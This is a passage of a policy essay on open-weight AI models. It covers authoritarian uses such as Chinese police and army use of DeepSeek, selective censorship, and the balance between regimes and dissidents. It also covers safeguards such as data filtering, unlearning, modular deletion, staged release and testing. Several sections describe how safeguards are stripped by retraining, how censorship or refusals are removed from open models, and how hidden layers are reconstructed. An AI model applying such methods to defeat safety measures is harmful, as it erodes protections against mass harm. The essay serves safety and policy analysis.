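There is less evidence of finished systems. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that can carry out support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. TechCentral's *How Beijing's army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025) reports that it runs on DeepSeek. The security company Recorded Future (2025) thinks the army probably uses DeepSeek for intelligence work, but bases this on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a model. Cheung and Lau report that some pilot projects have begun and that the police have adopted DeepSeek less than the army has.

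OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the most detailed police case, in which a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the chatbot to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The user described 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and more than 100 tactics. Operators filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts closed, spread a fake obituary of one activist, and posed as American immigration officials to frighten another. The user also claimed the province's teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, an open model that recognises objects in images.

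OpenAI found online activity that matched several of these operations, including the fake obituary, but could not confirm which models the teams had used. Most of the propaganda reached hardly anyone. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. The harassment may have worked better, because the user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up.

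| Case | Open model | How far it is known to have got |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, 2024 | Llama 2 13B | A research paper |
| Tool for watching protests abroad, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Code and a sales pitch |
| Army tenders, 2025 | DeepSeek models | Requests, and some pilot projects |
| Norinco P60, 2025 | A DeepSeek model | A vehicle shown to the public |
| Police operations against critics, reported in 2026 | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5, YOLOv8 | Some operations matched activity online, but the use of these models is one user's claim |

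Chinese police research continues. *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* (Zhang, July 2026) describes AI tools for classifying sensitive and illegal material, developed by researchers with links to law enforcement. Such tools don't necessarily need an open-weight model.

### How much AI helps a regime

A government can use AI without benefiting much from it. The best evidence that AI does help a regime concerns facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined whether the Chinese police reduced unrest by buying this technology. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies.

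Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an area usually centred on a city, rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes the effect of the AI hard to measure, because places with a lot of AI will also tend to have a lot of protests, even if the AI reduces them.

The researchers got round this problem by using the weather. On days when people are protesting somewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city join in, but it is unrelated to what the local police bought the year before. The researchers used 18 weather measurements to predict unrest, then checked whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest where the police already had more AI.

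An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, so weather that would otherwise have brought four extra protests brought three. The reduction was over half where the police had more cameras as well as more AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which makes it less likely that the real cause was a richer or better-run local government.

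The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about a half. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so something else the police did in the same places could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues checked whether past unrest or police hiring accounted for the result, and neither did. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

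They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI and put more of their recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol. That leaves protesters with fewer officers on the street to win over.

*AI-tocracy* is evidence about AI in general, not about open weights. The police bought the systems it studies from contractors, and its data end before language models became widely useful. Language models are better suited to a different part of repression, reading what people write.

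To learn what Chinese censors were looking for, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 social media sites soon after they appeared and checked later which had been removed. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013) reports that censors had removed about 13%. Criticism of the government was no more likely to be removed than praise. Posts about events that might bring crowds together were much more likely to be removed, even when they supported the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, censors also removed posts about a rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation, which had sent people in Zhejiang province rushing to the shops.

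King, Pan and Roberts confirmed the pattern in an experiment published in 2014, in which they posted their own texts on 100 sites. They also set up a social media site in China to learn how the censorship software worked. Many sites automatically held back posts that contained certain keywords, but keywords were a poor guide to whether a post was about collective action, so human censors had to correct the mistakes. Censors have become less tolerant of criticism since then, under Xi Jinping, so the finding that they tolerated it may no longer hold.

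When a government removes posts about gatherings but leaves complaints online, people who would march only in a crowd don't learn that others plan to go, and officials can still see what people are angry about. A language model should be much better than a list of keywords at distinguishing a joke about a march from a plan for one. Using a model, a government that can't afford thousands of censors could copy this selective censorship.

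### Which governments need open weights

The Chinese government hardly needs open models, because it can demand any model that a Chinese company trains, published or not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic therefore considers open release irrelevant to the danger from such a state. American open releases don't matter much to China either, now that the strongest open models are Chinese.

Most autocracies can't train a frontier model because they lack the chips and engineers, but many could afford a few racks of servers to run an open model. Soon after the White House ordered a review of open models in October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted that these models let America's adversaries use AI they lack the resources to build. It added that governments might find open models too unreliable for military or intelligence work and prefer to work with a developer.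 Open models have improved enormously since then, so unreliability is now less of an obstacle.

An open model also gives a government a tool that no foreign supplier can switch off. In August 2020, Belarus used equipment from Sandvine to block websites during protests over a disputed presidential election. Sandvine ended the contract the following month and stopped providing updates and technical support. A company that hosts an AI model could cut off the service entirely within hours.

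Many of these governments also buy AI from abroad. Beraja and colleagues found 176 export deals by Chinese facial-recognition companies. In *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, Dergacheva (2026) sees the suppression of protest as the main danger of AI in such states. A government without its own model can rent one from a Chinese company, which is unlikely to object to censorship.

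An authoritarian government might even use an American model. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who apparently worked for a contractor to Chinese provincial governments and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. They used it to write posts blaming data centres for high electricity prices. China has good models of its own, and OpenAI doesn't know why they chose an American one.

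A closed provider can at least refuse some requests. Another user in that investigation wanted a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice about storing data but didn't suggest how to collect it. In October 2025 it also refused to help the police-linked user plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

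The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, but that doesn't prove an open model replaced ChatGPT. A police force with hundreds of operators can write insulting posts without AI. The campaign's videos had at most four views each when OpenAI checked. Some users do plan to switch to open models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) mentions Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it about automating more of the work with DeepSeek.

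For a government that can't train its own model, the main benefit of open weights is independence from suppliers. Suppose such a regime has a 90% chance of being able to buy a comparable service, and the supplier has a 20% chance of withdrawing it during a violent crackdown. The regime then has a 72% chance of having the AI when it needs it most. With a copy on its own servers, the chance is close to 100%. If the supplier would never withdraw the service, the copy would only raise the chance from 90% to close to 100%.

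China may prefer to keep such governments dependent. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that Beijing promotes open models to make other countries rely on Chinese technology. The report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees have reason to emphasise this motive because they want America to reduce its own use of Chinese models. But some Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

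The supply of new open models may also shrink. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for offering a model on its hosted service and for releasing the model as open weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If DeepSeek approved a model only for hosting, a foreign security agency could still use it, but DeepSeek could read the agency's requests and cut off its access. A government on good terms with Beijing might accept that, though a dissident in the same country could hardly trust the service.

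### Whether the state or the dissident gains more

The Human Rights Foundation thinks AI may help dissidents more than dictators, because a dictator already has the staff that a small opposition group lacks. But that staff, along with data and the power to make arrests, also lets a dictator use a model's output to control people.

| | Security service | Dissident movement |
|---|---|---|
| People | Employees under orders | Volunteers who have to find and trust one another |
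| Data | Messages, phone records and camera footage | Public information and what members know |
| Hardware | Racks of servers | Usually a laptop or a private cloud service |
| Alternative to open weights | Often a model of its own or a foreign service | A company that may be able to read the requests or end the service |

The first three rows favour the state, but the last often favours the dissident. A release makes the most difference to whoever has the worst alternative, and that may not be whoever benefits most from AI.

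Suppose AI is worth ten units to a regime and three to its opponents. Without open weights, the regime can still get nine units, while its opponents can get only one. Releasing open weights then adds one unit for the regime and two for its opponents, even though AI as a whole helps the regime much more. If a poor, isolated regime could get only five units without open weights, the release adds five for the regime and still only two for its opponents. Open weights might therefore slightly favor dissidents in China but favor the government in a weaker dictatorship.

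Two units may be too high a figure for the dissidents in China. Webster thinks Chinese officials are probably right not to fear dissidents with open models. People in China face several layers of identity checks and surveillance when they go online and use the large platforms, so the police could probably trace anyone who tried to organise many people. Webster argues that discontent widespread enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the government with or without AI.

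Webster also mentions the political restrictions that Chinese developers train into their models, but users can remove them. In October 2026 the company Interpretic AI measured how often the open model Qwen3.8-27B censored its answers to political questions in Chinese, then published a version with the censorship removed. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), no independent group had repeated the measurements by 1 November. A dissident can run such a version privately, but still has to get past the identity checks to reach other people. The police can alter a model in the same way, for example to remove its refusal to profile activists.

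The Consumer Choice Center's *Open-source is for everyone, even your adversaries* argues, in response to the news about ChatBIT, that free societies would lose more than they gained by restricting open software. It compares AI with encryption, which the US government once classed as a munition and which now protects banking and private messages. The comparison is only partly convincing because a language model can help a government search the messages it is able to read, whereas encryption makes people's messages harder for it to read.

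Nobody can yet say how these gains balance in practice. *AI-tocracy* measured the effect of facial recognition on unrest, and a similar study of language models would have to compare places where the police adopted them with places where they did not. To isolate the effect of open weights, researchers would need to study governments that had no good substitute before a capable open model appeared. They would also have to measure how much the same model helped the opposition.

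Evidence from poorer autocracies is the hardest to get. OpenAI can report on people who use ChatGPT, and researchers can search the tenders that the Chinese army puts online. A small dictatorship's police could download a model and run it on servers they already own, without creating usage records at an AI company or publishing a tender.

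## Whether the harm can be removed and the protection kept

Most proposals for controlling powerful models limit who can have them. Suppose each holder of an open-weight model has a one in a million chance of causing mass harm in a given year, the highest rate considered earlier, and that protection from tyranny begins once 100,000 people have the model. The formula for at least one attack then gives these results:

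| Holders | Chance of mass harm per year | Protection from tyranny |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | None |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | Begins |
| 1 million | 63% | Yes |
| 5 million | 99.3% | Yes |
| 10 million | more than 99.9% | Yes |

Cutting the number of holders from a million to 10,000 lowers the yearly risk of an attack from 63% to 1%, but it also removes all the protection from tyranny. With 50,000 holders, the risk is 4.9% and there is still no protection. Beyond several million holders, adding more barely raises the risk, because an attack is already almost certain.

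The trade-off gets worse if only some holders would resist a tyrant. If one in ten would, protection needs a million holders, which brings a 63% risk of mass harm. But if each holder's chance of causing mass harm is one in a billion, a million holders bring a risk of only 0.1% a year, and there is much less reason to limit their number. The table also gives every holder the same chance of causing mass harm. If the few dangerous people get their copies early, keeping later users out removes protection and hardly reduces the risk.

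A developer that publishes a leading model can't keep the number of holders small anyway. Z.ai's Hugging Face listing, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in one month soon after the weights came out. Downloads are a poor count of holders, but if each had been a separate person, the table's assumptions would give a 34% yearly risk.

It may be better to limit what the model can do. If removing some of its knowledge made each holder 100 times less likely to cause mass harm, a million holders would create the same 1% yearly risk as 10,000 holders of the full model, and the protection would remain.

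Removing the harm while keeping the protection works only if attackers and dissidents need different abilities. For a pandemic, they mostly do. Resistance movements, and journalists or auditors trying to uncover a plot, need help with planning, translation and coding, but they don't need to know how to make a virus spread more easily. An attacker needs specialised virology as well as planning, and the attack fails if any essential part is missing. Doctors and vaccine researchers would lose useful help if the virology were removed, but a provider could vet many of them and give them a model that retains it.

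### Training a model without the dangerous material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea that a model can't reveal information it never learned. They trained language models from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

The researchers first used another AI model to draw up a list of keywords from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these keywords and were kept. The rest were flagged, and the strictest filter removed all of them. In a milder version, a small AI classifier read the flagged documents for the last stage of training and put back those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

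The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that didn't show the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

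The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood 10,000 steps of this retraining, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on Wikipedia text, which quickly broke some of those other safeguards, did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

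This is the best evidence that a safeguard can survive publication, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it is unclear whether resistance on this scale would meaningfully hinder misuse. An attacker with a few thousand dollars could retrain the model for much longer, if they could find enough suitable text.

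Filtered models can also use dangerous information that someone gives them. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well. An attacker could connect such a model to a library of virology papers. The researchers point out that this person could also search the papers without a model, but a novice may not know what to look for or how to combine what they find. Casper and colleagues say nobody had directly tested, in large models, whether a model with no background in virology would be as poor a guide as a human novice.

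Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, made the models much worse at using the supplied passages. But none of the defences worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the passages. Teaching models false biology often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Anthropic's researchers removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from their training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that this cut a model's margin above random guessing by 33% on questions about such weapons. On a test where guessing scores 25%, that would lower a model's score from 40% to 35%. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. They think filtering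 works better when a developer removes a whole scientific field than a narrow topic. Developers rarely say how much they removed, so it is hard to tell why the results differ.

Nobody knows how well these results carry over to the largest models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open models, gives a reason for optimism in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. Much of biology consists of particular laboratory findings, such as which reagent works under which conditions, and a model has to read these because it can't work them out by reasoning. The company admits that a capable enough model might reconstruct some of what its developer removed.

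### Safeguards added after training

Filtering cannot help a developer that has already trained its model. Researchers have tried many ways to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model or make its safeguards hard to remove. Casper and colleagues find that the inventors of these methods often report that the methods withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps of retraining, and many fail within dozens. The most durable methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

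According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some leading "unlearning" methods. These methods apparently hide knowledge instead of erasing it, so a small change to the model can bring it back.

A safeguard also has to withstand the best attacker, because one person who breaks it can publish the result for everybody. Suppose 50 skilled teams try to restore a model's missing knowledge, each with an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. If a successful team shares its version, each holder is as likely to cause mass harm as they would have been without the safeguard.

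### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

In July 2026 AE Studio, an American technology company, and Anthropic published a method that lets a developer train one model and then delete selected knowledge from it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes adding small modules to every layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, most of the learning goes into the virology module, and the rest of the model sometimes stays frozen. Deleting a module removes the knowledge stored in it. When the model trains on ordinary text, a random module is occasionally switched on, so that the model works well whichever modules the developer later keeps.

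Researchers first tested deletable modules on children's stories, putting four of 48 story topics in separate modules. After they deleted a module, the model predicted stories on that topic almost as poorly as a model that had never seen any. They then trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting these modules worked nearly as well as filtering the training data, and the deleted knowledge was very hard to restore through malicious retraining. When they tested an unlearning method alongside it, retraining brought back almost all the knowledge.

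With this method, a developer can get 2⁴, or 16, versions of a model from one training run with four modules, while filtering would take 16 runs. The method also works better than filtering when labels are imperfect. When the researchers removed the labels from half the training data, dangerous text that a filter would have missed still tended to train the right module.

A developer could publish the model without its virology module and give the complete version to approved vaccine laboratories. The module would be worth stealing, because a thief could presumably attach it to the public model.

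Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but it is at an early stage. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, about 1/150 as many as GLM-5.3, and Anthropic has not used the method in its products. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, so they don't know how much deleting a module would hinder someone attempting a real task.

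They also found that removal works better in larger models, but only in comparison with complete models of the same size. As models grow, those without the virology module fall further behind the complete ones in virology, but they still get better at it. A very large model without the module might therefore know more virology than a small complete one, and a developer would have to test whether it knew enough to be dangerous.

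### Why hacking is harder to remove

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that the same cybersecurity knowledge can help someone repair a flaw or exploit it. Hacking also depends less on rare facts than virology does. A model that understands programs well, writes good code and keeps trying after failures already has most of what it needs to hack. Removing those abilities would leave the model of little use to programmers, including those in a resistance movement.

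Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a harmful ability that is closely tied to a useful one, as offensive hacking is to defence.

Training a model to find security flaws can also make it better at exploiting them, as happened with GLM-5.3. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, and its ExploitBench score for building attacks rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The company said this kind of ability had developed faster than it expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, so its hacking skill did not come from general coding training alone. But the company hadn't meant to make it so much better at exploiting the flaws it found.

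Removing hacking skill from open models would also remove the main protection they offer against hackers. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because closed models refused to help. A model that knew nothing about attacks would have been equally useless. Developers therefore have more reason to control when the public gets a model than to remove its hacking skill.

### Release after a delay, with defenders first

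When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it gave selected security partners access and held back the weights for two weeks. It also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said its models had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying weights (eWeek).

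Two weeks is enough time to test a model but not to repair the world's software. Moody's found that known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch. If the same share of the remaining organisations installs fixes each day, that median implies that about 11% have done so after 14 days and 90% after 289 days. Programmers also have to find the flaws and write the fixes before anyone can install them.

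A nine-month delay would protect far more people from hackers, but only if no other developer published a similar AI model in the meantime. In Commey's model, withholding achieves little once attackers have a substitute. Extra months help against a pandemic only if governments use them to prepare, for example by installing air filters or stockpiling tests.

A short delay in releasing a model's weights does little to weaken the protection from tyranny, but the danger is that the delay never ends. Regimes usually take years to dismantle the checks on their power, and a movement that gets a model three months late can still use it.

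Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages. Defenders would first use the model through a service the company monitors, and vetted researchers would examine its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Customers could also retrain the model on the company's servers, where the company could still cut them off. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it would profit from this stage. It says the earlier stages should not automatically lead to releasing the weights, and it has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next.

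Closed providers offer defenders early access too. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two levels of access for approved defenders, along with a model made for cybersecurity. This requires no public release, but the provider decides who counts as a defender.

Some proposals would let only approved people download the weights. CFG, a European think tank, suggests that some future models might be available only to verified users for approved purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also argues for levels of release between fully open and fully closed. But if 10,000 approved users each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63%. After a leak, the model is open to everybody, including people the developer refused.

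A developer could prevent this by publishing most of the model and keeping a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run the model without access to those servers. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts, at least in the small models that researchers have tested. The developer could also shut the model off, so this arrangement would not give a dissident the main advantage of open weights.

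### Tests before release

A test of an open-weight model has to measure what the model could do after someone has altered it. A closed model's filters and account bans stay in place after release, but an open model's may not. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Concordia AI and Z.ai, therefore recommends that developers treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

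It sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish the weights of a green model, restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one. The limits depend on how well society can cope, so the same model might be too dangerous today and acceptable after people have repaired their software. Adjusting the limits this way is sensible, but it makes them harder to check than a fixed score and leaves developers a lot of room to favour their own models.

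Thinking Machines tested its open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in roughly the way the framework recommends. It ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations, and retrained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. It found that the models posed no greater danger than existing open models, and published the weights. This result supports releasing models behind the frontier, though small increases in risk can still add up over many releases.

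Testing mistakes also matter more when nobody can recall the model. Suppose a test wrongly passes one dangerous model in ten. After it has been used on seven dangerous models, there is a 52% chance that at least one has passed.

Government testing has often come too late or left out open models. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights. In June President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The voluntary testing plan that followed in August covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking capabilities. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to add powerful open models.

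Amodei's plan for mandatory, worldwide testing would go much further, though it would exempt the weaker models that start-ups and universities tend to make.

### Safeguards that wear off and testers who gain power

People who oppose release can accept all these measures and still argue that they only delay the harm, because someone may restore what a developer removed, retraining gets cheaper, and another developer may publish an unfiltered model. This objection is strong against safeguards added after training. It is weaker against filtering the training data, because an attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge rather than uncover what is already there. But even perfect filtering protects people only while every comparable open model is filtered too.

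People who support release worry more about whoever runs the tests. White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints, according to Fortune (2026). A worldwide rule would address his objection about China if China joined.

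Whoever controls testing can also come to control who may publish. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the White House's testing rules while open-source developers were largely left out. The government finalised the rules in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. While the rules are secret, developers who haven't seen them can't prepare for the tests, and the public can't tell whether a model failed because it was dangerous or because an official disliked the company.

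A narrow test would be harder to abuse than a test for anything that threatens "national security", which would give officials far more freedom to block a model that helps their critics. For example, a government could publish a limit on how much a model may help with making viruses, let several independent laboratories check the result, and allow release if it made no decision by a fixed date. Some of the test questions would have to stay secret, because attackers could use them and developers could train models to pass them, but the government could still publish the standard and the reasons for each decision.

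Governments could also censor models by filtering their training data. Users can currently remove the political restrictions that Chinese developers train into open models, because the models still contain the forbidden facts. If a government made developers remove those facts from the training data, restoring them would be as hard for dissidents as restoring missing virology knowledge would be for an attacker. Dissidents could still give the model banned documents to read, if they could obtain them.
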